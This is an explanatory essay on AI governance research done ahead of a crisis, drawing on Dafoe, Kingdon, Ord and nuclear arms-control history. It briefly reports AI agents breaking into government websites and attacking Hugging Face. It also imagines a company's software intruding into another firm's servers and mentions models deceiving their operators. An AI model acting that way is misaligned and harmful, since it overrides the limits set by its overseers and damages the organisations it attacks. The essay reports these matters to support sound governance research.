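# Building Strategic Research Capacity on AI Coordination Before a Crisis

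## What strategic research on AI coordination is

Strategic research on AI coordination is the study, before any emergency, of how the companies and governments that control advanced artificial intelligence could act together if events suddenly forced them to. It is part of the wider field of AI governance and draws on political science, law, economics and history as much as on computing. It starts early because nobody knows how much time there is. *Governing the AI Revolution*, the announcement of a talk by the political scientist Allan Dafoe at CISAC, a Stanford University centre for security studies, describes a need for solutions by "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline".

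### The basic terms

Strategic research studies who will make the important decisions about AI, what they will want, and which arrangements would help them decide well. Dafoe's lecture slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, describe a typical project, which is to find out how the United States government can influence AI companies and how the companies can influence the government.

Coordination means that developers or governments adjust their conduct to one another's, by agreement or by shared expectation. A treaty that caps each side's missiles is coordination by agreement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) has a recent example of the looser kind, coordination by shared expectation. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, unilaterally committed to giving outside evaluators the sort of access its own employees have. Sam Altman, who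 runs its rival OpenAI, replied on social media that his company would do the same.

Shared expectations can also push rivals into an arms race. In the podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe pointed out that a race needs little more than each side's belief that the other is already racing. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin said this off the cuff while commenting on schoolchildren's science projects, but security analysts around the world took it seriously.

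A crisis is an event or discovery that forces leaders to make decisions about AI within hours to months, with high stakes and poor information. For example, a company might learn one morning that its software has broken into another firm's servers, and have until that evening to choose which machines to switch off, before anyone knows how far the intrusion went.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier developers, but a start-up that sells a legal-advice program running on Claude is not. The category has no exact boundary, which matters when writing it into law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes an essay of 30 November 2026 in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for federal legislation. He wanted the rules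 to bind only companies at or near the frontier, but according to the Chinese edition of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he did not specify the amount of computing power or level of capability at which they would apply, and left that to a regulator.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a developer might commit to testing every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to not releasing a model with this ability until certain safeguards are in place.

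The second half of that example is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action once a stated threshold is crossed. Companies can also make such promises outside any framework. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised that once it has a new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve later ones.

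### Neighbouring kinds of work

The field closest to strategic research on AI coordination is technical safety research. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) distinguished safety researchers, who study how to build AI, from governance researchers, who study the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. For example, finding a way to stop a model from deceiving its operators is safety research, while working out how to get three competing companies to adopt that method, when it slows each of them down, is strategic research.

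*AI Governance* (2026), a proposal on the Technology Policy Institute's website, takes this separation far. It describes an institute of about fourteen resident scholars, with a budget of roughly $12 million a year, that would need no access to companies' models or training data because its questions concern actors, incentives and institutions. That seems right for much of the work, but not all of it. For example, whether one company can confirm another's restraint without learning its secrets depends on what an outsider can observe about a model. Dafoe put that question in the technical part of his agenda, which he regarded as the foundation for everything else.

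Everyday policy advice starts from a decision that someone already has to make. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December 2026, six companies that had signed an accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month. A policy adviser can say what an auditor's contract should contain, and has a deadline for doing so. A strategic question is what the other five companies should do if one auditor reports that a model is out of control, and the accord's timetable sets no deadline for answering it.

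Strategic research also differs from forecasting. Forecasters estimate how likely something is and when it will happen, while strategic researchers work out what should be ready if it does. Dafoe's slides illustrate the difference with physicist Leo Szilard's account of a 1939 disagreement with Enrico Fermi. Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was about 10 percent likely and that the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard did not need a higher estimate to conclude that the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take every precaution.

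Strategic researchers still rely on forecasts, with some discomfort. Dafoe cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave about a 10 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within a decade, but cautioned that nobody had shown that these experts were good at judging probabilities. The researchers also make one kind of forecast themselves, about how particular companies and governments will behave.

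### Where the field came from

When Wiblin interviewed Dafoe in 2018, people in Dafoe's circle still called the subject "AI strategy", and his group at Oxford, the Center for the Governance of AI, had almost a dozen members. He compared the field's position to that of technical AI safety two years earlier, when researchers had only just begun to admit an interest in it. The group's annual report, GovAI (2018), described the field as "in its infancy".

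Dafoe's research agenda came out in August of that year. It opens with a scenario in which a leading laboratory comes to believe that, with a big push, it could develop superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. Dafoe asks what the laboratory would need to know, what advice governments would want, and what international arrangements would keep firms and countries from racing. He defines the problem of AI governance as preparing for this scenario, along with AI's other high-stakes consequences.

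Dafoe sorted the research into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a city. Work on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. Work on AI politics is like studying what developers, residents and businesses each want and how they might get in one another's way. Work on ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan. Dafoe wrote the agenda for readers who already prioritized extreme risks, and he said that its focus on these risks did not imply that they were probable. In a later essay, *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) argued that most of the value of such research comes from what it gives later decision-makers besides written answers.

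*Advanced AI governance* (2023), a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, divides existing research by purpose. Problem-clarifying research tries to define the challenge. Option-identifying research looks for the actors who could address it, the levers they hold, and how others could influence them. Prescriptive research sets priorities and drafts concrete proposals. For a temporary halt to training new models, for example, a problem-clarifying study might estimate how many companies could soon build a dangerous system, and an option-identifying study might examine whether executives, chip suppliers or ministers could stop them. Prescriptive work would draft the terms of the halt, including the conditions for resuming training.

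Much of the first kind of research examines what *Advanced AI Governance* calls strategic parameters, meaning features of the world that determine which measures are suitable, such as the speed of technical progress or the number of leading developers. According to the review, people who disagree about what to do often do so because they disagree about these parameters. The review found more organised literature on describing the problem than on drafting proposals, and estimated that it captured at best about 70 percent of the relevant work, partly because so much was unpublished. In a crisis, a minister with three days to decide has more use for a draft agreement than for another account of why agreement is difficult, and cannot use a memo that has never been shared.

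The Technology Policy Institute's proposal suggests that the field still lacked basic tools in March 2026. Its model is RAND, the American research organisation whose scholars and affiliates spent some fifteen years developing ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack. The proposal claims that AI governance has no comparable vocabulary and no institution dedicated to building one. Both claims support its request for money to found such an institution, so they should be read with some caution. The claim about institutions is the easier one to dispute, because Dafoe's group had taken up closely related work eight years earlier.

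### The questions researchers ask

For coordination, the field's concerns lead to several practical questions, including who would have to agree. If two companies slow down and a third carries on, the two lose ground and the danger remains. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, makes the same point about countries, each of which is under pressure not to slow down alone. The employees therefore asked the US government to support an international effort. Fewer parties might need to agree if the leaders were far enough ahead, and how much a large lead matters was already an open question in Dafoe's agenda.

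Strategic research also covers what an agreement should contain. According to ABC News's summary of his proposals, Amodei ranked several possible deals between governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Getting the United States and its adversaries to test models before release would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI models develop better versions of themselves, would be harder still. The ranking roughly follows how much each side would have to give up.

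Any such deal raises the problem of verifying that each party is keeping to it. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. But UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. Rivals would have to agree on how to measure it before they could tell whether anyone had passed a threshold.

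Who has the authority to act is partly a legal matter. Competition law prohibits rivals from colluding, and a court might treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News, although Altman also said that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption before they work on safety. Amodei proposes a statute that would let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI's proposal did not specify the government's role or the penalty for a company that broke the rules.

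The remaining question is which developers can be relied on, and little has been written about it. *Advanced AI Governance* has many pages on when advanced AI might arrive, but only one entry on the dispositions and values of the companies that will build it. That entry covers how cautious they are likely to be, and its example is an expectation that they will "race forward" while making a "naive safety effort". The review also lists surveys of how far the public and AI practitioners trust various developers, but these measure reputation, which may have little to do with conduct.

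A good answer to one of these questions can make up for a poor answer to another. When it is easy to check what a rival is doing, nobody needs to know much about the rival's character. In a crisis there may be no time to set up the checks, and leaders would then have to rely on what they already believed about one another.

### Why the question is practical in 2026

The laboratory Dafoe described in 2018 was hypothetical. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into government websites in the United States and Australia and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. UA.News, citing the broadcaster Euronews, attributes the agents to OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reports. *AI's most powerful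 CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Anthropic later delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to UA.News. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards. But each company had paused on its own, and OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. ABC News listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from President Donald Trump as obstacles to closer coordination.

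Whether research before an emergency is worth doing therefore depends on whether preparation helps the people who must decide under pressure, and on what researchers, companies and governments can usefully prepare. It also depends on whether a developer's statements and actions in calmer times predict whether it will act responsibly in a crisis.

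## How research done in advance reaches a decision made under pressure

Dafoe's 2020 essay *AI Governance* gives a two-stage model of how research done in advance can influence decisions. Research first produces assets, meaning anything it leaves behind that a later decision-maker can use, such as an answer, a plan, a trained adviser or a trusted contact. Then, perhaps years later, someone draws on those assets to make an important decision.

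### What research leaves behind

Dafoe had many kinds of decision-maker in mind, from AI researchers and activists to chief executives, generals and heads of state. His assets include technical solutions, strategic insights, competent advisers, the credibility and connections those advisers have built up, and a shared perception of the risks among the decision-makers themselves. If the heads of two rival companies already agree on what would make a model too dangerous to keep running, they will not have to argue about it when one of them finds such a model.

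People disagree about which assets deserve the money. Under what Dafoe calls the product model, research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. Research on COVID-19 vaccines fits this model because people could foresee what the useful result would be. Under his field-building model, most of the value comes from how research benefits the researchers and their field. Researchers learn the subject, gain authority, meet colleagues and train newcomers. Suppose a researcher spends a year on a paper about inspecting data centres, and no official ever reads it. The year achieved nothing under the product model, but it could still be valuable under the field-building model because the researcher may have become the expert a ministry calls three years later.

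Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written answer. For technical safety research he gave the written product a larger share, though still less than half. These figures are his judgement. He gave no calculation, and measuring the share would require tracing a fair number of real decisions back to what influenced them. He pointed out that researchers have reason to exaggerate what their papers will achieve, because they depend on grants and publications. But Dafoe's own group recruited and trained researchers, which may have inclined him to understate it.

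Dafoe's footnotes also imply that the figure should change over time. He wrote that the product model becomes more suitable as a problem becomes clearer, grows more urgent and needs a written solution. His extreme example is drafting the constitution of an important new institution. Some AI problems have moved in that direction since 2020. Now that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, a careful legal memo on the question is more useful than it was before. The two models also overlap. Dafoe thought the best way to build the field might still be to aim for good papers, much as governments award science grants on merit but justify the spending by the trained people and new businesses it produces.

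### What has to exist before a policy window opens

Dafoe's model does not explain when the second stage begins or why decision-makers use one asset and ignore another. Political scientists have studied both questions for governments. A policy window is a short period in which governments can adopt measures that were politically impossible before. The idea comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, for which he interviewed people involved in American health and transport policy.

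*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains Kingdon's view that noticing a problem, working out options and choosing one are separate activities, which run in three "streams" and can happen in any order. In the problem stream, attention jumps from one issue to another. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often with some other problem in mind. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood give leaders a motive to act or take it away. A window for policy change opens when the three streams meet, but most windows close before anyone uses them.

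The streams move at different speeds. Attention can shift in a day, but a proposal for major change usually takes much longer to develop. Officials, academics and lobbyists pass it around and revise it, in a process Kingdon called "softening", until it looks workable and affordable, fits the specialists' values, and has some chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians. Advocates therefore finish their proposals early and wait for a suitable problem. Cairney and Zahariadis add that politicians may give a problem sustained attention only once they know a solution exists. If so, having a proposal ready can help advocates keep a window open as well as use it.

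Disasters can open policy windows. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who has studied earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills, narrowed Kingdon's loose term "focusing event" to something researchers could measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, repeats his definition. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, concentrated on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will attract. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he concedes that his theory can explain an event's influence only in retrospect. It is therefore little help to a researcher who wants to know which AI incident to prepare for.

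An AI crisis might not meet the definition of a focusing event. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model could know about it for weeks before any official or journalist does. Its executives would have to make their most important choices in that time, so anything meant to help them would have to be inside the company already. AI could also do its damage slowly. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, even though it profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the media. They also cite research suggesting that policy windows tend to open through experience accumulated over several events rather than after a single one. A researcher whose proposal is not adopted after one incident therefore has reason to keep it up to date for the next.

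These accounts imply that three things must be in place beforehand. Someone must have described the problem well enough for people to recognise it, because Kingdon found that even a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds". A proposal must have been through the softening process. It also needs an advocate whom the decision-makers trust, because Cairney and Zahariadis stress that policymakers never have enough time or information to settle a question on the evidence, so they decide whom to believe.

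The decision also needs a way to be carried out. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a report from the London policy institute Chatham House, compared the responses to three earlier crises. It found that crises speed up the use of existing legal powers, international forums and emergency procedures but rarely create new ones. Preparations for a joint halt to training might therefore consist of an agreed description of a dangerous training run, engineer-checked terms for stopping, an adviser whose calls the chief executives will answer, and legal permission for the companies to talk to one another.

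Cairney and Zahariadis report 311 substantial applications of Kingdon's theory between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. But they also say that few of these studies go into much depth or stay faithful to his concepts, and they ask whether the theory is more than a flexible metaphor. The theory also describes governments, whereas the first decisions in an AI crisis may be made at a company where one person can act in an afternoon. It probably applies to companies to some extent, because Kingdon drew on a 1972 model of how organisations make decisions, in which people with ready-made solutions look for problems to attach them to.

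### Which work to do early

In July 2014, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should work on preventing human extinction and comparable catastrophes, given that some assets take much longer to create than others and some go out of date much sooner. He began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more the later it is done. Someone who spends ten years on one way of making AI safe may discover that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

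Ord then described kinds of work that are more valuable when done early. Course setting means checking whether the whole effort is heading in the wrong direction, which is easier to correct at the start. Self-improvement covers education, better organisation and political influence, all of which are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. He thought one early hour of recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although he warned that a movement that grows too quickly might change its values or collapse.

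He was least certain about serial depth, the need to finish one stage before beginning the next, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the one above. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he described an idea that he thought took longer to reach. A country could prove that it was disarming by cutting its weapons in half with a huge circular saw, where the other side's spy planes could watch. This would let a rival confirm the destruction without relying on trust, a problem that is easy to overlook at first.

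Ord found it "quite plausible" that specific research done early could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. This fits Dafoe's 80 percent, and the reason is similar. People with skills and good reputations can turn to whatever problem arrives, while a detailed paper is little help if it addresses the wrong problem. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because both men were guessing, and Dafoe's essay thanks Ord for his input, so their guesses were not independent.

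Ord also based the timing of his advice on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He therefore expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. He recommended general preparation for the decade to 2024 and more specific research in the decades after that. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, with a median date of 2038. By transformative he meant powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and fast enough to double the rate of scientific progress. He warned that anyone who waited for the uncertainty to be resolved would have time only for "knee-jerk responses".

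He thought slow projects could still be worthwhile. He guessed that if a person's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would remain the best option about half the time. His example was Dafoe's field, AI governance. Ord did not know what Dafoe meant by the term when they met about ten years earlier, but by 2026 the field had hundreds of practitioners. Even so, Ord's 2014 timetable implies that a larger share of work should now be specific, such as drafting the terms of agreements, than when he wrote it.

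### What access and ageing do to the value of a plan

A small calculation shows how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are hypothetical. Take a draft agreement under which three developers would suspend training. Let h be the chance that a crisis arrives in any given year if none has arrived yet. Let d be the share of its remaining value that the draft loses each year, as the models, companies and laws it refers to change. Let u be the chance that decision-makers use the draft when the crisis comes, and B the benefit if they use it while it is fully up to date. The expected value over five years is then

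uB × Σ h(1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹(1 − d)ᵗ, with the sum running from t = 1 to t = 5.

The expression h(1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹ is the chance that the first crisis comes in year t, and (1 − d)ᵗ is the share of the draft's value that remains by then. For h = 0.3, the two parts look like this:

| Year | Chance that the first crisis comes this year | Value left if d = 0.2 | Value left if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 50% |
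| 2 | 21% | 64% | 25% |
| 3 | 15% | 51% | 13% |
| 4 | 10% | 41% | 6% |
| 5 | 7% | 33% | 3% |

Multiplying each year's chance by the value left and adding up the results gives about 0.52 for the slower decay and 0.23 for the faster one. If u = 0.1, the draft is worth about 0.05B in the first case and 0.02B in the second. The chance of a crisis over the five years is 83 percent in both cases, but the draft that ages faster is worth less than half as much. Yearly revisions that brought d down from 0.5 to 0.2 would therefore be worthwhile if they cost less than about 0.03B in total.

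Access matters as much as quality because the formula multiplies them. Raising u from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the value of the draft, as doubling B would. It also raises the value more than stopping the decay altogether, which at d = 0.2 would raise it only from 0.05B to 0.08B. In practice, access may also have more room for improvement, since a one-in-ten chance that decision-makers use a draft could in principle rise tenfold, while few competent drafts could become ten times as good.

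Better access can mean lower quality. Suppose that softening the draft removes 40 percent of its benefit but raises the chance of its use from 10 to 25 percent. The weaker draft then has an expected benefit 50 percent higher than the original's. This supports compromise only if the weaker version would still work. For example, everyone might sign on to a halt that let each company decide when to resume training, but such a halt might achieve nothing.

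The calculation counts only the first crisis, keeps the yearly risk constant, and ignores that people will probably be slower to use a visibly outdated draft. The result also depends heavily on h. Ord's one-in-five chance over five years corresponds to about 4 percent a year, which with d = 0.2 would reduce the value of the draft to about 0.01B. But he was estimating the chance that world-transforming AI arrives, and a crisis can begin with much less, such as a serious break-in by a company's software.

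The value of u may depend on how close a researcher is to the decision-maker. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm, suggests that members of Congress listen to sources close to them, often their own staff, before they turn to outside experts. The post therefore recommends getting to know the staff years ahead and writing proposals short enough to serve as the starting point of a negotiation. It presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Its three examples of American crisis legislation all came out of relationships inside the government, which is discouraging for outsiders who hope to do the same. Outsiders also compete with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists who, by the post's count, work on AI. An independent researcher should probably assume a low u unless someone in office has already asked for advice.

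### Do plans written years ahead fail?

Dafoe himself raised the most obvious objection to all this in *AI Governance*, where he predicted that any plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail". He drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch of their dangers helped Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But when governments attempted such control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details no early plan could have contained, including espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of the negotiators.

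Dafoe replied with Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". He said that years of reading and conversation had taught him much about international control that he could not easily write down, but could apply to a particular situation when it arose. This is plausible, and most people who have prepared for a difficult negotiation will recognise it, but it is hard to disprove because planners can say they learned something even if leaders ignore the plan. A fair test would compare the quality of the advice that prepared experts and equally able newcomers give under pressure.

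Some plans stay usable for years. Chatham House cites a US-led draft amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The draft was ready years before governments were willing to agree on the Kigali Amendment in 2016, and it helped them move relatively quickly once they were. It was likely to last because it changed an existing treaty and dealt with a known group of chemicals. In the illustration's terms, its d was low. An AI agreement that lists particular models, or sets its limits at today's levels of computing power, would become outdated much faster than one that settles who must notify whom and who may inspect. The objection is therefore stronger against detailed blueprints than against short drafts that leave the numbers blank, provided that someone stays available to fill them in.

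### Is policy made in a crisis bad policy?

Another objection is that prepared plans do get used in a crisis, but that a crisis is the wrong time to use them. On this view, frightened people with poor information pass measures they would reject on a calmer day. Research on focusing events gives this some support. DeLeo and colleagues note that new legislation after a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned from it, since many such laws only increase funding for existing programmes, without any check on whether those programmes work. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because rival advocates flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

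The meaning of an event is also open to dispute. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that interest groups often try to widen or contain an issue after a disaster. In his 2019 paper, he called his earlier theory, in which events teach people about the "real" problem, incomplete at best. He argued that large events become symbols, which each side interprets to suit its goals. One company could cite a serious AI incident as proof that only large, careful developers should train powerful models, while a smaller rival could cite it as proof that the large developers had been careless.

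The usual reply is that leaders will act in a crisis whether or not anyone has prepared good options for them. Chatham House argues that past crises have often produced governance, though not reliably good governance, and that those who are unprepared have it imposed on them. Developing countries, for instance, had little say in the financial rules made after the 2008 crash. On this view, a government without a careful draft of its own may adopt someone else's. Some policy made after disasters has also been substantial. DeLeo and colleagues credit the Exxon Valdez oil spill with breaking a long deadlock in Congress and leading to a law that considerably changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

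This reply shows that good preparation is better than none, but a particular proposal may still be bad. According to gabsherm, surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of September 2001. People who think that law went too far will regard this as a case where preparation did harm. In the illustration, a harmful proposal has a negative B, so better access increases the expected loss. Researchers who want influence in a crisis therefore have a particular duty to seek out critics while there is still time to listen to them. They can also write an expiry date into a draft so that lawmakers have to reconsider it once they know more, though a useful measure will lapse too if attention has moved elsewhere by then.

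## What earlier crises show about prepared expertise

Experts had worked on the problem before several well-known crises, so these cases provide some evidence about whether such work helps. Leaders sometimes adopted what the experts had prepared, but other times rewrote it or did something else. Before COVID-19, British planners had prepared for a different disease.

### The plan to control atomic energy

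Physicists began thinking about how to control nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill, and then Franklin Roosevelt, to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Bohr did not specify how to verify an agreement or dispose of existing weapons. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who held senior posts in American wartime science, told the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing scientific information and letting an international organisation carry out inspections. By November 1945 Bush had a staged plan that ended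 with the United States giving up its bombs.

The most detailed plan came from a committee that the secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up on 7 January 1946 under Dean Acheson. The committee gave the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and three industrial executives. According to the introduction to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they first met on 23 January and worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks. Most of them knew little about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them the subject and then led the drafting. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is dated 16 March. The consultants could write it quickly partly because they drew on earlier work. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history of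 the bomb, the report's basic philosophy was the one Bush and Conant had set out about eighteen months earlier.

The consultants did not believe that inspectors could enforce a ban while each country ran its own dangerous facilities. They proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own all the raw material for bombs and carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could still run power stations under licence. The authority would spread its plants around the world so that, if the arrangement collapsed, no country would be far ahead of the others. But the belief that civilian uses were safe to leave to individual countries relied on a technical mistake. Oppenheimer thought operators could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope so that nobody could make a bomb from it, which turned out to be impossible.

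The consultants did not present their own plan, because President Truman gave that job to Bernard Baruch, a financier. Baruch changed the plan considerably before announcing it at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He demanded an end to the Security Council veto in atomic matters and swift punishment for violators. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources to come first, before the United States had given up much. Williams (2005) calls the Baruch Plan revolutionary, but the Soviet Union had little reason to accept it. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, which was just as unacceptable to the Americans. In December ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto.

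In *AI Governance*, Dafoe complained that Baruch had distorted the consultants' plan and argued for it badly. But he and Zaidi later judged that the failure had more than enough causes. By the middle of 1946, American officials had given up hope of an agreement, and both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. A better spokesman or a better plan would probably have failed too, so the outcome is weak evidence of the quality of the experts' work.

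The earlier stages are more informative. In less than two years, an idea that Churchill had treated as close to treason became the official policy of the only country with the bomb. Public fear of an even worse war after the one that had just ended helped the experts, but Zaidi and Dafoe argue that nobody could have drawn up the consultants' plan without a scientist. Some of the thinking also outlasted the negotiations. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the Baruch Plan with a legacy in nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep civilian material out of weapons.

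The scientists did much worse when the decision depended on access. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, controlled who could see its secrets and won arguments by pointing out what his opponents did not know. He convinced Truman that the American nuclear monopoly would last a long time. Bush, Conant and Leo Szilard expected the Soviet Union to catch up much sooner, but secrecy rules prevented them from arguing their case properly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Groves nearly replaced Lilienthal's consultants with his own advisers, and when Truman appointed Baruch, the scientists were unhappy but had no effective response. Dafoe concluded from this history that experts need trusted access to whoever holds power "in the room", and the episode supports him.

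### The arms control thinkers and the treaty of 1972

By the late 1950s some American experts had moved from looking for a way to abolish nuclear weapons to asking how two hostile countries could keep them and still make war less likely. In the summer of 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling, the physicist Hans Bethe, the engineer Jerome Wiesner and others met for a study in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The blog post *Endless Summer* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) traces two of the field's most admired books to that meeting. Also in 1960, *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, published a special issue on arms control. President Kennedy later called the issue the "Bible" on the subject, according to the academy's own history of the project, *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*.

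Schelling and others developed the idea of strategic stability. If two countries could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, neither would gain by striking first or need to fire in a hurry for fear of losing its weapons. A nationwide missile defence would upset this balance, because the country that had one might attack and then rely on it to stop whatever its victim could still launch. The rivals should therefore agree to leave their own cities undefended, a conclusion most people would not reach unaided. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two missile defence sites each.

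Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that the treaty grew out of the experts' ideas. He called them an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy to pursue. On his account, the American government adopted their ideas as the basis for negotiations, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote them into the treaty. The process took about twelve years. Some of the experts carried the ideas into government themselves, including Wiesner, who had served on Eisenhower's scientific advisory committee and became Kennedy's science adviser. Adler also found that the community was really several factions united by opposition to the same rivals. If he is right, experts can be influential without agreeing on everything.

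Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for strategic stability cannot by itself explain the treaties of the period. He traces the partial test ban of 1963 largely to the superpowers' fear that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and reopen the question of Berlin. In 1969, with the Vietnam War turning the public against military spending, the Senate approved Richard Nixon's missile defence programme by a single vote. By late 1970 Nixon had little to show for his foreign policy and needed a success, so the White House sped up the arms talks. He privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the resulting agreements, but he used the arms controllers' arguments when he presented them to Congress.

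Later events also fit Cameron's account better. The United States continued to develop more accurate missiles and missiles with several warheads, which Schelling thought would make a first strike more tempting. In 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks". This would be surprising if his theory had been guiding American policy.

The two accounts are compatible up to a point. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims people have for arms control agreements (disarmament, stability, and advantage over the other side) and argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded because its supporters managed to serve all three. The experts may have supplied the treaty's design and a respectable reason for signing it, while Nixon's political troubles explain why he wanted a deal just then. Cameron notes that American missile defences worried Moscow most.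 The Soviet Union would have wanted to limit an opponent's superior technology even if nobody had written a theory of stability. The treaty's restriction of defences is therefore weaker evidence for Adler than it seems, given how counterintuitive the idea is. There is fairly good evidence that expertise shaped the treaty but only weak evidence that expertise caused it.

Wiesner had wanted to reach a much wider audience than presidents. In his foreword to the *Daedalus* issue, *Arms Control*, he complained that Americans had left the subject to specialists, and warned that without public understanding the country would not find agreements it could accept. Public pressure did matter, but according to Cameron it came mostly from anger about Vietnam.

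### Twenty years of listening for explosions

A treaty against nuclear testing needs a way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Diplomats in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, to work out how countries could pool their seismic records. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. They spent their first years on design and held their first worldwide trial in 1984, followed by others in 1991 and from 1995. For most of that time, no negotiations on a complete test ban were under way.

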